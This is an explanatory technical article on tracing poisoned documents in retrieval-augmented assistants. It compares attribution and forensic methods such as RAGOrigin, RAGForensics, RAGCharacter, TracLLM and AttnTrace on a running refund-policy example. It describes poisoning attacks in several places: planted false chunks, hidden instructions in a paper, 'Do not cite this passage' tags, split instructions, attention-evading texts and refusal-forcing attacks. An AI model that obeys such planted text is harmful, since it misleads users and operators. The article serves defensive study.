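Suppose a user asks about refunds, receives the correct answer of 14 days and reports it as wrong. Without documents, the model doesn't produce that answer, so the supposed error seems to come from the knowledge base. The traceback then flags the genuine policy pages because they support the reported answer. After the team removes them, the assistant stops giving that answer, and the repair appears to have worked. If an attacker has planted a text stating a 90-day refund period that previously ranked too low to enter the prompt, it may now be included.

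The papers on RAGOrigin and RAGCharacter assume that users report honestly. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that false reports could defeat RAGOrigin. Reviewers for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy added that the assumption might be impractical where users are untrusted. Honest but inexact reports are less of a problem. When the researchers used a language model to paraphrase the bad answers, RAGOrigin still correctly classified at least 98% of the texts it examined.

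The RAGOrigin paper recommends human review, citing *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022), which traces poisoned training data in neural networks. In a RAG system, the reviewer should first check the log to confirm that the assistant gave the reported answer, then compare that answer with a source outside the knowledge base, such as the signed refund policy. The reviewer can't rely on the knowledge base to settle the dispute, because an attacker may have written much of what it contains on the subject. They also shouldn't judge by the number of complaints, since one person can open many accounts.

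Human reviewers also make mistakes. Ahmed and colleagues had two PhD students label 200 answers as current, superseded or unclear, and the students disagreed on 48 of them. If 0.1% of 100,000 daily questions led to a report and each report took five minutes to review, the company would also need more than eight hours of review a day. It could reduce that time by requiring review only when a report would lead to a deletion.

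### Applying the tests to the refund complaint

The refund team first confirms in the log that the assistant gave the period as 90 days. The policy's owner confirms that the correct period is 14 days, so the report is genuine. Retrieval put three chunks with the 90-day period in the prompt, at ranks 1, 2 and 4, and the legitimate chunk with the 14-day period at rank 3.

The team then asks the model the question ten times without documents. It declines to answer eight times and answers 30 days twice, so the 90-day figure probably didn't come from the model itself. The team also masks the three suspect chunks in the stored prompt and replays it ten times. The answer is 14 days every time, which is strong evidence that those chunks caused the bad answer.

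When the team removes the same chunks from a copy of the index and searches again, the assistant still says 90 days. The new prompt contains two more 90-day chunks, originally at ranks 7 and 8, so the unchanged answer doesn't rule out an attack.

The company has never offered 90-day refunds. The ingestion log shows that one account uploaded all five chunks within ten minutes, in five separate documents, and the policy's owner knows nothing about them. The team therefore treats them as planted. If the chunks had come from an old page about a 90-day Christmas offer, the tests could have given the same results, and the team would only have needed to withdraw that page.

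## Which of the retrieved texts caused the answer?

The refund team masked three chunks together because all three contained the words "90 days". In a longer prompt, or one where the false claim appears in several wordings, the suspect texts may be harder to identify. Attribution methods score every text in the prompt for its effect on the answer. Most remove texts and measure what changes, which works badly when an attacker has planted several texts making the same claim.

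### Removing one text at a time

The simplest method is leave-one-out. The investigator removes one chunk from the stored prompt, keeps the rest, and measures how far the probability of the reported answer falls. The score of chunk i is

sᵢ = p(answer with all chunks) − p(answer with all chunks except i)

Suppose the model always answers "90 days" if the prompt contains any of the planted chunks at ranks 1, 2 and 4, and "14 days" otherwise.

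| Chunks removed | Answer | Fall in the probability of "90 days" |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 1 (planted) | 90 days | 0 |
| Rank 2 (planted) | 90 days | 0 |
| Rank 3 (genuine policy) | 90 days | 0 |
| Rank 4 (planted) | 90 days | 0 |
| Rank 5 (legitimate) | 90 days | 0 |
| Ranks 1, 2 and 4 together | 14 days | 1 |

Removing one planted chunk leaves two others, so the answer doesn't change and each planted chunk scores zero, just like the legitimate ones. An investigator who trusted these scores might conclude that the planted documents did not contribute to the error.

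The same weakness appears in real models. In *TracLLM*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) ran the PoisonedRAG attack against a Llama model with five planted texts per question. The model received 50 retrieved texts, from which each attribution method selected five suspects. Leave-one-out found 24% of the planted texts on Natural Questions, 27% on HotpotQA and 34% on MS-MARCO. Picking five texts at random would have found about 10%.

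AttriBoT, another attribution tool, has the same problem because it approximates leave-one-out. According to *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026), it compares the logarithms of the two probabilities, which are equal if the probability doesn't change. The paper adds a rule that uses AttriBoT's scores to distinguish what the model already knew from what it took from the prompt. If no chunk has a positive score, the rule attributes the answer to the model's own knowledge, which would be wrong for the refund prompt.

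Removing a passage is also a weak test of whether the model used it at all. In *Cited but Unused* (2026), leave-one-out had an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.67 across six models. AUROC is the chance that a method ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. According to the paper, leave-one-out scores poorly because deleting a passage removes support for every possible answer at once, without forcing the model to choose between them.

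An investigator can also do the reverse and give the model one chunk at a time. Each planted refund chunk produces "90 days" by itself, so all three score highly. In the TracLLM tests, this single-text method found 87% of the planted texts on Natural Questions and took under two seconds per answer.

The single-text method fails when planted texts work only in combination. For example, one chunk might state that premium customers have 90 days to claim a refund, and another that every customer now has premium status. Together they can produce the false answer that every customer has 90 days, even if neither does so alone. Wang and colleagues built pairs of this kind and tested them on GPT-4o mini. The single-text method found only 36% of the planted texts, while their own system, TracLLM, found 91%. Leave-one-out should detect such a pair, because removing either text breaks the argument.

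### Averaging over combinations

Shapley values, which come from game theory, handle both cases. Imagine adding the chunks to an empty prompt one by one, in random order, and recording how much each raises the probability of the reported answer. The Shapley value of a chunk is its average contribution over all possible orders:

φᵢ = average of [v(earlier chunks and i) − v(earlier chunks)]

Here v is the probability of the reported answer when the prompt contains only the chunks in parentheses.

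In the refund example, the first planted chunk added raises the probability from 0 to 1, and the other two add nothing. Each of the three comes first in a third of the orders, so each scores 1/3. The legitimate chunks score 0. If two chunks work only together, the second one added raises the probability from 0 to 1, so each scores 1/2.

A five-chunk prompt has 32 possible combinations of chunks. The refund team could test each one ten times, to allow for varying answers, in 320 calls to the model. Fifty chunks have more than 10¹⁵ combinations, so investigators must sample random orders of the chunks. Wang and colleagues found 82% of the planted texts on Natural Questions with ten sampled orders. This took 152 seconds per answer on a server with four data-center GPUs. For stories averaging about 18,000 words, twenty orders took more than an hour per answer.

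ContextCite removes random sets of texts, records the probability of the answer each time, and fits a linear model that predicts this probability from which texts were present. Each text's score is its weight in the linear model. The fitting method favours models with mostly zero weights, on the assumption that only a few texts matter.

A linear model adds up separate contributions, but planted texts that repeat each other don't contribute separately. If ContextCite keeps each refund chunk with probability 1/2, a planted chunk changes the answer only when the other two planted chunks are absent. This happens a quarter of the time, so the chunk's weight is about 1/4. With five such chunks the weight would fall to 1/16, while the Shapley value would be 1/5. The problem can also occur without an attack. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) warns that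 it is unrealistic to treat retrieved documents as independent, because documents collected for one question tend to overlap.

ContextCite did better in practice than this example suggests, perhaps because a real model's confidence often rises with each repetition. In the TracLLM tests, it found 83% of the planted texts on Natural Questions, using 500 random combinations instead of its default 64. It did much worse in *Cited but Unused*, where its AUROC on one Qwen model was 0.507, no better than guessing. That paper tested whether a claim came from the prompt at all, rather than which text in the prompt was responsible.

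### Searching long prompts in groups

TracLLM reduces the cost of Shapley values by scoring groups of texts before individual ones. With 200 passages and five suspects to find, it proceeds as follows:

1. It divides the passages into eight groups of 25.
2. It scores each group as if it were a single text.
3. It keeps the five highest-scoring groups and discards the rest.
4. It halves the remaining groups and scores them again, until each contains one passage.

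This takes about six rounds, and no round scores more than ten groups.

A planted text may contribute nothing in most orders because another planted text came first, so TracLLM averages only the highest 20% of each text's contributions. With Shapley values alone, this raised the share of planted texts found on Natural Questions from 78% to as much as 90%. The full system also runs leave-one-out and the single-text method, and keeps each text's highest score.

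Wang and colleagues prove that TracLLM with Shapley values finds all the responsible texts in two idealized cases: when any one of them is enough to produce the answer, and when all of them are needed. The proof assumes that TracLLM is asked to return at least as many texts as are responsible. Real prompts can fall between these cases. For example, a model might give the false answer only when planted chunks outnumber genuine ones.

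The group search would save nothing for the refund assistant, since there are only five chunks. It is meant for assistants that read dozens of passages or whole documents.

### Using the model's attention

As a language model writes, it computes attention weights, which determine how much each earlier token influences the next one. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses these weights to score the retrieved texts without repeatedly removing some of them to see how the answer changes.

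Averaging the attention from the answer to each text gives mediocre results for two reasons. Attention collects on a few tokens, such as full stops, so averaging over the whole text dilutes the signal. When several planted texts support the same answer, they also share the attention, which lowers each one's score. AttnTrace therefore counts only the five tokens in each text that receive the most attention. It repeats the measurement on 30 random selections of 40% of the texts, so that fewer planted texts share the attention at once.

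The table shows the share of planted texts that each method found in the PoisonedRAG tests. Each test had five planted texts among 50, and each method flagged five suspects. All methods ran on the same Llama model.

| Method | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO | Seconds per answer (Natural Questions) | Information needed from the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 24% | 27% | 34% | 33 | Answer probabilities |
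| Single text | 87% | 77% | 75% | 2 | Answer probabilities |
| Shapley, ten orders | 82% | 75% | 72% | 152 | Answer probabilities |
| ContextCite | 83% | 74% | 75% | 180 | Answer probabilities |
| TracLLM | 89% | 80% | 79% | 144 | Answer probabilities |
| AttnTrace | 96% | 95% | 89% | 9 | Attention weights |

When an attacker split one instruction into four pieces and scattered them through a long document, AttnTrace found 77% to 87% of the pieces across three sets of documents. RAGOrigin, which scores each text separately, found 28% to 37%, and RAGForensics found 1% to 13%.

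Wang and colleagues also tried to write planted texts that would draw little of the model's attention. They tested 50 questions with one such text at the end of each prompt, and AttnTrace found the text every time the attack succeeded. The optimization couldn't lower the text's attention to the level of ordinary text while still producing the false answer. Several coordinated texts might be harder to find.

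### Closed models and fixed quotas

Companies that rent a model from a provider usually can't see its attention weights, and may not be able to get the probability of a particular answer. Without that probability, TracLLM can replay the prompt and measure how many words the new answer shares with the reported one. AttnTrace, which needs attention weights, can run on a surrogate, an open model given the same prompt and the reported answer. With Llama 3.1 8B as the surrogate for GPT-5, AttnTrace found 97% of the planted texts on Natural Questions. This is indirect evidence about GPT-5, because the attention weights come from the surrogate. Replaying the prompt on the original model can confirm the result.

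Asking the model which passages it used can miss planted texts, especially if they contain instructions not to cite them. In the TracLLM tests on Natural Questions, GPT-4o identified 88% of the planted texts, but only 50% when Wang and colleagues added "Do not cite this passage" to each one.

The results in the table depend on setting each method to return exactly as many texts as were planted. When the attacker planted only three, fewer than AttnTrace was set to return, it still found 99% of them on Natural Questions, but about 40% of the texts it returned were not planted. In the refund prompt, asking for five texts would flag every chunk, including the genuine policy. A ranking doesn't show where the planted texts end, so the team needs to look for a gap in the scores, read the texts, and check by replay.

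### From a chunk to a phrase

RAGCharacter goes further and looks for the responsible words within a chunk. It needs only query access to the model. *Needle-in-RAG* describes five stages in the program's second pass, but the program stops early if a test that takes little compute succeeds.

1. **Answer match.** The program finds the highest-ranked chunk that contains the reported answer, ignoring case and spacing. It masks the matching words and replays the prompt once. If the bad answer disappears, the search is over.
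2. **Chunk masking.** Otherwise, it masks up to five whole chunks, one at a time, and selects the one whose absence weakens the bad answer most. It tests only chunks that contain the answer, unless none do. The higher-ranked chunk wins a tie.
3. **Sentence masking.** It splits the selected chunk into sentences and masks up to five of them in turn, starting with any that contain the answer. If one succeeds, the program goes straight to bisection. If none does, it keeps the best two.
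4. **Phrase masking.** It tests up to 12 shorter phrases, preferably from those two sentences.
5. **Bisection.** It repeatedly halves the best span (a continuous piece of text) and keeps a shorter piece that still suppresses the bad answer. It stops after six steps or when the span is four characters long.

The program then masks the resulting span and replays the prompt. If the bad answer persists, it starts another round with that span still masked, up to a default limit of three rounds.

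The limits add up to about 30 replays per round, or 36 if each bisection step tests both halves, so three rounds would need at most roughly 90 to 110. Many cases should need far fewer, because the answer match often identifies the responsible text in one replay. The paper reports no running times. An operator whose model gives varying answers would also need to repeat each test, and five repetitions could raise the maximum to more than 500 calls.

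Redundant texts are a problem here too, because chunk masking is a form of leave-one-out. In the refund prompt, the chunks at ranks 1, 2 and 4 all supply the "90 days" claim, so masking any one chunk doesn't change the answer, and the tie goes to rank 1. Masking a sentence or phrase within that chunk, even "90 days" itself, wouldn't change the answer either. Bisection then has little to guide it and might settle on a harmless fragment.

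If the first round masks the false claim, the next two rounds can mask it in the chunks at ranks 2 and 4. A fourth planted chunk in the prompt could exceed the default limit, and an attacker who plants five chunks per question may fill all five places. The team could raise the limit, or mask all the chunks that support the answer and then restore them one at a time. Each planted refund chunk would then bring back "90 days" by itself.

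### How well RAGCharacter located the planted words

*Needle-in-RAG* tested RAGCharacter on Natural Questions and MS-MARCO with six models: Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 mini and two versions of Gemma. Two of the five attacks it used were the versions of PoisonedRAG with and without knowledge of the retriever. The other three were AbvDecoding, which writes readable text that ranks highly and steers the model; CorpusPoison, which changes tokens so that a passage matches many questions; and GASLITE, which tunes passages to rank highly for questions about a chosen subject.

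The scores measure overlap in characters. Suppose the guilty span is 40 characters long, and a method flags 50 characters that include 36 of them. Its precision is 36/50, or 0.72, and its recall is 36/40, or 0.90. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.80

The paper also reports intersection over union, which divides the shared characters by all the characters in either span. In this example it is 36/54, or 0.67. The paper's "character false positive rate" is the share of flagged characters that were wrongly flagged, 14/50 or 0.28. The usual false positive rate instead divides the wrongly flagged characters by all the characters that should not be flagged.

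The table compares RAGCharacter's average F1 scores with those of RAGOrigin, which flags whole texts.

| Attack | RAGCharacter, Natural Questions | RAGOrigin, Natural Questions | RAGCharacter, MS-MARCO | RAGOrigin, MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AbvDecoding | 0.87 | 0.09 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| CorpusPoison | 0.98 | 0.14 | 0.96 | 0.26 |
| GASLITE | 0.86 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| PoisonedRAG, retriever unknown | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
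| PoisonedRAG, retriever known | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.24 |

On average, 0% to 23% of the characters RAGCharacter flagged were false positives, depending on the attack and question set. RAGForensics scored almost the same as RAGOrigin.

### Is the comparison fair?

The large gap in the table is mostly due to the score, which measures character overlap. A method that flags whole texts can't do well on it, even if it always picks the right text. Suppose 36 characters of a 500-character chunk caused the answer. A method that correctly flags the chunk has a recall of 1 but a precision of only 0.072, which gives an F1 score of 0.13. That matches the scores of RAGOrigin and RAGForensics for PoisonedRAG without retriever knowledge on Natural Questions. When Wang and colleagues counted whole texts in their AttnTrace tests, RAGOrigin found 99% of the texts planted by the same attack for the same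 question set.

The scores also depend on which span the benchmark labels as poisoned. The low scores for whole-text methods imply that it labels only a small part of each chunk. That suits a genuine page with one altered line better than the original PoisonedRAG attack, in which the attacker writes the entire planted text and none of it needs to be preserved.

For a fairer test, the paper also adapted the older methods to return short spans. On Natural Questions, averaged over the four open models, the adapted RAGForensics scored between 0.36 and 0.72 and the adapted RAGOrigin between 0.38 and 0.82, depending on the attack. RAGCharacter scored between 0.85 and 0.98. The gap is still substantial, but the paper calls these adaptations "best-effort". They prompt a language model for a short piece of evidence and can fall back on the whole chunk if that fails. The scoring would penalize a sentence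 containing the false claim for every extra word, even though the sentence would be useful to an investigator.

A more serious concern is that the published overlap scores use RAGCharacter's attribution span, not its causal span. The causal span comes from the masking and bisection, while a fixed rule chooses the attribution span, normally by selecting the words that match the reported answer. The scores therefore mainly measure how well answer matching locates the marked text, not whether bisection finds the right words.

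The choice of cases also favours answer matching. Like RAGCharacter's default trigger, the tests depend on overlap between the answer and the prompt, and they count an event only if the model gave one of the planted answers. With GPT-5 mini, 3% to 10% of the questions produced such an event, so its averages are based on few cases. One of those averages, for GASLITE on MS-MARCO, was only 0.32.

This approach works better for a planted chunk that states "the refund period is 90 days" than for a hidden instruction. If a chunk tells the model to multiply the usual refund period by six and add six days, the model may answer "90 days" although that figure appears nowhere in the prompt. The default trigger would then skip the event. An investigator can force the second pass to run, and it will test chunks without an answer match, but the published scores give little idea of how well this works.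 *Needle-in-RAG* acknowledges that its method may work better on attacks that state the answer explicitly, and that responsibility may be spread over several phrases or chunks.

### What an investigator gains from a span

A span is most useful when an attacker has altered a genuine document. Suppose a 600-character chunk from the real refund page contains the return address, the conditions for sale items and one changed figure. With a chunk-level result, the team knows only that something in the chunk caused the wrong answer. If RAGCharacter identifies "90 days", the team can search earlier versions of the page for the edit that introduced those words. It may also be able to correct the figure without deleting the rest of the page.

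AttnTrace can also help find hidden text. Wang and colleagues used it on an 18,350-word research paper containing a concealed instruction to give the paper a positive review. GPT-4o mini had recommended acceptance after reading the paper. In 36 seconds, AttnTrace gave its highest score to the 100-word segment containing the instruction. A reviewer can then inspect that part of the original file, where the words may be white or too small to notice.

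The investigator should keep both of RAGCharacter's spans, because the shortest text whose removal changes an answer may not be the text the attacker wrote. For example, masking the word "refund" in a planted sentence could stop the model from using the sentence, even though the false part is "90 days". The attribution span shows where the reported claim appears, while the causal span shows which words the answer depended on in that prompt. If the spans are in different chunks, the team should replay the prompt with each whole chunk masked before treating either as the source of the error.

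## How are the other planted texts behind the same answer found?

Most of the attribution methods in the last section score only the texts that the model received. For the refund complaint, they can identify the planted chunks at ranks 1, 2 and 4, but not those at ranks 7, 8, 11 and 13. Two of these four enter the prompt once those three planted chunks are removed.

Some planted texts can end up just below the cutoff without the attacker planning it. Zhang and colleagues point out in the RAGOrigin paper that this can happen when an attempt to make a text rank highly falls a little short. It also happens when an attacker plants more texts than the prompt can hold.

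RAGForensics and RAGOrigin start at the top of the ranking for the reported question and work down until a stopping rule applies. This avoids having a language model check all 100,000 chunks, which would flag too many legitimate ones even at a low error rate.

### An idea from poisoned training data

Both systems draw on research into a different attack, in which someone poisons a neural network's training data so that it misclassifies certain inputs. Shan and colleagues traced these attacks back from a single misclassified input. Scoring training examples one at a time worked poorly, because each of the many poisoned examples contributes little to the attack. Influence functions, a standard way to estimate the effect of one example, had less than 69% precision and recall on a small image set. On a larger one, the calculation hadn't finished after 15 days on four GPUs.

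Shan and colleagues therefore searched for groups. Their program clusters the training examples by their effect on the network's parameters, the numbers it learns in training. It then finds clusters that the misclassification doesn't depend on by using unlearning, which approximates the effect of leaving a group out of training. It discards those clusters and repeats until only the responsible examples remain. Across six types of attack, more than 98.4% of the examples the program flagged were poisoned, and it found 96.8% of the poisoned ones.

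A RAG operator can't use this program directly, because planting a document doesn't change the model's parameters, and a company that rents its model can't see them anyway. But the operator can start from one bad answer and narrow down the suspect texts without knowing how many were planted. When Zhang and colleagues adapted the clustering method to retrieved texts, its accuracy ranged from 67% to 100%, depending on the attack and question set.

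### How RAGForensics works

RAGForensics needs the question, the reported answer and the number of chunks that the assistant normally retrieves, K. It then runs a loop:

1. It retrieves the K highest-ranking texts, leaving out any it has already flagged.
2. It shows each text to a judge, a language model that decides whether the text tries to induce the reported answer.
3. If the judge answers yes, it flags the text as planted. Otherwise, it adds the text to a list of harmless ones.
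4. If the list has fewer than K texts, it returns to the first step.

The judge can be a different model from the one that gave the bad answer. It must use no outside knowledge and ignore whether the answer is true, since a judge that checked facts might overlook a text's influence. Before its verdict, it must write a short explanation, which a human reviewer can also check. Zhang and colleagues used these detailed instructions partly because a model's safety training might interfere when the text is harmful.

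The table shows the refund case, assuming that the judge makes no mistakes. All ranks are the original ones.

| Round | Ranks retrieved | Newly flagged | Harmless chunks so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 4 | 3, 5 |
| 2 | 3, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 7, 8 | 3, 5, 6 |
| 3 | 3, 5, 6, 9, 10 | None | 3, 5, 6, 9, 10 |

RAGForensics stops after the third round because it has five harmless chunks. It has found five of the seven planted refund chunks, and the next customer who asks the same question will get an answer based on legitimate text. But the other two planted chunks, originally at ranks 11 and 13, are now at ranks 6 and 8. If someone deletes one of the top five chunks, perhaps because a policy has expired, the planted chunk at rank 6 will enter the prompt. A customer who words the question differently might also retrieve the planted chunks.

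The team could reduce this risk by collecting more harmless texts than the prompt holds before stopping. Retrieving seven chunks per round and stopping at seven harmless ones would have found all seven planted chunks. Nobody knows the right number in advance, but judging a chunk takes only one call to the model, so the team could continue until it had 20 or even 50 harmless chunks. It should also save the judge's verdicts, because the published algorithm judges some texts again in each round and would make 15 calls here to examine ten chunks.

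Missing a planted chunk does more harm than flagging a legitimate one. If the judge flags a legitimate chunk, the search continues one chunk further, and a reviewer can restore the chunk later. A missed planted chunk, however, counts towards the five harmless ones and ends the search sooner. For example, if the judge missed the chunk at rank 4, the loop would flag ranks 1, 2, 7 and 8 and stop, leaving the missed chunk second in the next customer's prompt.

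### Results for RAGForensics

Zhang and colleagues tested RAGForensics on three question sets with three attacks. Two of the attacks were the versions of PoisonedRAG with and without knowledge of the retriever. The third replaced the false passage with an instruction to give the attacker's answer. The researchers planted five texts per question and set K to 5. GPT-4o mini was both the assistant's model and the judge.

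| Question set | Accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 99.2–99.6% | 0.4–1.6% | 0–0.4% |
| HotpotQA | 97.4–98.2% | 1.6–2.4% | 1.2–3.2% |
| MS-MARCO | 98.3–99.4% | 1.2–2.7% | 0–0.8% |

A simpler method, asking the assistant's model to explain which texts it had used, identified planted instructions slightly more accurately than RAGForensics. Its accuracy was 100% versus 99.6% on Natural Questions, and 99.1% versus 98.2% on HotpotQA. On the PoisonedRAG attacks, however, it reached only 83% to 91%.

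A more capable judge didn't reliably help. On MS-MARCO, RAGForensics missed 7.6% of the planted instructions with GPT-4o as the judge and none with GPT-4o mini.

RAGForensics also worked with up to 40 planted texts per question, but it's unclear whether it would find the refund chunks at ranks 11 and 13. The texts in these attacks start with the target question or a tuned version of it, so they probably fill the top ranks without gaps. In the refund case, five legitimate chunks rank above the last two planted ones.

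### How RAGOrigin widens the search

RAGOrigin, which came from the same research group, can continue past the first K harmless texts. It ranks the store by similarity to the question and divides the ranking into blocks of K texts. It gives each block to the assistant's model as if the retriever had returned only those texts, and a second model checks whether the response matches the reported answer. If mᵢ is the number of matches in the first i blocks, the search stops when

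mᵢ = i/2

At that point, half the blocks have reproduced the bad answer and half have not. The texts in all these blocks form the attribution scope, the part of the store that RAGOrigin examines closely. If m blocks reproduced the bad answer, the scope contains 2mK texts, where K is the number of texts per block.

In the refund case, the first block holds three planted chunks and the next two hold two each. Suppose the model answers "90 days" from each of these three blocks but not from any later block. RAGOrigin then stops after six blocks, with a scope of 30 chunks that includes all seven planted refund chunks. The result depends on how the model responds to each block.

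| Blocks that produce "90 days" | Chunks in the scope | Planted refund chunks in the scope |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 10 | 5 |
| First two | 20 | 7 |
| First three | 30 | 7 |

The outcome in the first row could occur if the three legitimate chunks in the second block lead the model to answer 14 days. RAGOrigin would then miss the same two planted chunks that RAGForensics misses.

The stopping equation also causes a problem if the first block does not reproduce the bad answer, which can happen because answers vary between runs. If no blocks match, the equation never holds and the program would search the entire store. Zhang and colleagues say they want at least half the blocks to give a different answer, so it would be safer to stop when mᵢ is at most i/2. But that rule could end the search after a single block, so the team should run the first block several times before relying on it.

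### Scoring the texts

RAGOrigin gives each text u in the scope three scores. Let q be the question, r the reported answer, and |q| and |r| their lengths in tokens.

- **Embedding similarity:** ES(u) = sim(E(q), E(u)), the similarity between the embeddings of the question and the text.
- **Likelihood of the question:** SC(u) = (1/|q|) Σ log P(qⱼ | u, q₁ … qⱼ₋₁), the average log-probability of the question's tokens after the model has read the text.
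- **Likelihood of the bad answer:** GC(u) = (1/|r|) Σ log P(rⱼ | u, q, r₁ … rⱼ₋₁), the average log-probability of the reported answer's tokens after the model has read the text and the question.

The first two scores reflect the retrieval condition for a planted text, and the third reflects the generation condition. The second score, the likelihood of the question, corrects for cases where the retriever ranks an irrelevant text highly, because such a text does little to help a model predict the question. The last two scores need token probabilities, so RAGOrigin gets them from a proxy, an open model that the operator runs. The prompt for the third score is the second score's prompt with the answer added, so one pass through the proxy should be enough for both.

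The scores have different scales. RAGOrigin therefore subtracts each score's mean over the scope and divides by its standard deviation, which gives a z-score. The responsibility score is the average of the three z-scores:

RS(u) = [z(ES(u)) + z(SC(u)) + z(GC(u))] / 3

The next table gives invented but plausible values for four of the 30 refund chunks.

| Chunk | Similarity | Question | Bad answer | Responsibility score |
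|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 1, planted | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.77 |
| Rank 3, genuine 14-day policy | 1.4 | 0.8 | −0.9 | 0.43 |
| Rank 13, planted | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 1.07 |
| Rank 20, legitimate | −0.5 | −0.4 | −0.5 | −0.47 |

The genuine policy ranks well above the planted chunk at rank 13, but it makes "90 days" less likely, which lowers its overall score.

### Splitting the scores into two groups

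RAGOrigin separates the scores into two groups with k-means clustering instead of using a fixed threshold. K-means assigns each score to the nearer of two centres, moves each centre to the average of its scores, and repeats until the groups stop changing. RAGOrigin then flags the texts in the group with the higher average as planted.

If the seven planted refund chunks average 1.4, the other 23 must average about −0.43, because scores over the whole scope average zero. The boundary is halfway between the two averages, at 0.49. RAGOrigin flags all seven planted chunks, and the genuine policy, at 0.43, falls just below the boundary. The page that best answers the question is the most likely false positive because two of the three scores measure relevance. A reviewer should look closely at flagged texts near the boundary.

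Unless every text has the same score, RAGOrigin produces a higher-scoring cluster even when the store contains no planted texts, so it cannot return "none" after a false report. The z-scores make this error harder to notice because they stretch small differences among ordinary texts to the same overall spread as large ones.

The team should therefore use the tests described earlier to confirm the cause of the bad answer before running RAGOrigin. It should also save the scores from before normalization. If no text makes "90 days" much more likely than the others do, the split probably means little.

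### Results for RAGOrigin

Zhang and colleagues evaluated RAGOrigin on five question sets with nine attacks, collecting 100 bad answers for each combination. Five of the attacks were meant to produce false answers and four to produce refusals. As before, there were five planted texts per question and K was 5. GPT-4o mini answered the questions and checked the blocks, and an eight-billion-parameter Llama model was the proxy.

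Accuracy was at least 97% in all 45 combinations. The false positive rate never exceeded 3%, and the false negative rate always rounded to zero. On Natural Questions, the attribution methods ContextCite (64% to 76%) and AttriBoT (53% to 69%) were much less accurate.

These rates seem to cover only the texts in the attribution scope, where planted texts are common. In the tests on Natural Questions, a perplexity filter, which looks for improbable wording, flagged almost nothing and still scored 50% to 64%. That implies between a third and a half of the texts it examined were planted. A false negative rate calculated this way would not count planted texts outside the scope.

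RAGOrigin coped well with several changes to the tests on Natural Questions:

- When users paraphrased the attacker's target question, accuracy stayed at 98% or higher.
- When the number of planted texts varied from 5 to 50 per question, the method missed at most 3% of them.
- With a half-billion-parameter Qwen model as the proxy, accuracy was at least 97%, so the operator doesn't need a large model for scoring.
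- When different attackers promoted different false answers to the same question, accuracy was again at least 98% for the reported answer.

If one attacker promotes a 90-day refund period and another promotes 60 days, tracing "90 days" may leave the 60-day chunks in place, because they don't make the reported answer more likely. The team would need to trace "60 days" separately.

### What each part contributes

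Zhang and colleagues also tested simplified versions of RAGOrigin on Natural Questions. The table is based on the assumption that they reported the versions in the order they described them.

| Version | Accuracy across nine attacks | Highest false positive rate | Highest false negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity only | 90–100% | 13% | 2% |
| Likelihood of the question only | 92–100% | 10% | 0% |
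| Likelihood of the bad answer only | 89–100% | 15% | 1% |
| All three, without normalization | 95–100% | 6% | 0% |
| All three, with a fixed top-K scope | 20–100% | 25% | 80% |
| Full RAGOrigin | 98–100% | 3% | 0% |

Each score by itself found nearly all the planted texts. Combining them mainly reduced the number of legitimate texts flagged by mistake.

Restricting the scope to the top K did far more damage, probably because it left the clustering without legitimate texts for comparison, not because planted texts lay below the cutoff. Each question had five planted texts and K was 5, so the planted texts often filled the entire scope. The clustering then split them into two groups and cleared the lower one. The results fit this explanation. Under the Phantom attack, for example, the method flagged no legitimate texts but missed 80% of the planted ones.

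The wider scope can therefore reach planted texts below the cutoff, as in the refund case, and it gives the clustering some legitimate texts for comparison. This experiment is mainly evidence for the second use.

### Cost, scale and a changing store

RAGOrigin took at most 2.17 seconds per bad answer on average, compared with 1.3 to 1.4 seconds for the assistant to answer a question. The researchers used a server with eight data-center GPUs and ran many steps in parallel, so a smaller machine would take longer. GPT-4o mini cost no more than $0.0004 per bad answer. At 100 reports a day, the refund company would pay about four cents a day, plus the cost of running the proxy. RAGForensics had a similar running time and cost.

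To test a larger store, Zhang and colleagues combined three collections into one of 16.7 million texts and asked the Natural Questions again. RAGOrigin's accuracy was 98% to 100%, with at most 2% false positives and 1% false negatives. Size alone should matter little, because RAGOrigin examines only the texts closest to the question. Adding many more pages about refunds could make a harder test than adding millions of pages about other subjects.

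The knowledge base may also change between the bad answer and the investigation. When the researchers added ten relevant texts per question during that interval, RAGOrigin still classified at least 98% of texts correctly, and the share of planted texts it missed rounded to zero. They didn't test an attacker who reverses an edit before the investigation starts. In that case, the team would have to run the trace on a saved copy of the index.

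The team should also use an exact search for the trace, because RAGOrigin assumes a complete ranking of the store. An exact search over 100,000 embeddings takes little enough compute to run once per complaint.

### Does the attack stop after removal?

For attacks that aimed at a false answer, deleting the texts that either method flagged almost always stopped the attack. In the RAGOrigin paper, the attack success rate after deletion was at most 5% with RAGForensics and 1% with RAGOrigin. In the original RAGForensics tests, the rate was higher on HotpotQA, at 6% to 12% of questions. The two papers used different retrievers, which may explain some of the difference.

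Across the RAGForensics tests, deleting planted texts restored the right answer for between 40% and 84% of questions. Zhang and colleagues raised this to at least 96% by also adding a correct text for each question, tagged with an instruction to treat it as the latest information. An operator who uses this method has to keep the tag out of other people's uploads, or an attacker could put it on a planted text.

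RAGForensics failed badly against attacks that force refusals. The table shows the attack success rate after the researchers deleted the texts it flagged. "Jamming" is the blocker-document attack by Shafran and colleagues. BadRAG and Phantom respond to chosen trigger words, and AgentPoison targets the memory or knowledge base of AI agents. In these tests, the target output for all four attacks was the same refusal, "I can not provide false or misleading information".

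| Question set | Jamming | BadRAG | Phantom | AgentPoison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 68% | 78% | 90% | 93% |
| HotpotQA | 89% | 69% | 74% | 56% |
| MS-MARCO | 63% | 82% | 86% | 97% |
| BoolQ | 55% | 91% | 97% | 82% |
| SQuAD | 82% | 92% | 96% | 65% |

With RAGOrigin, every figure in this table would be zero.

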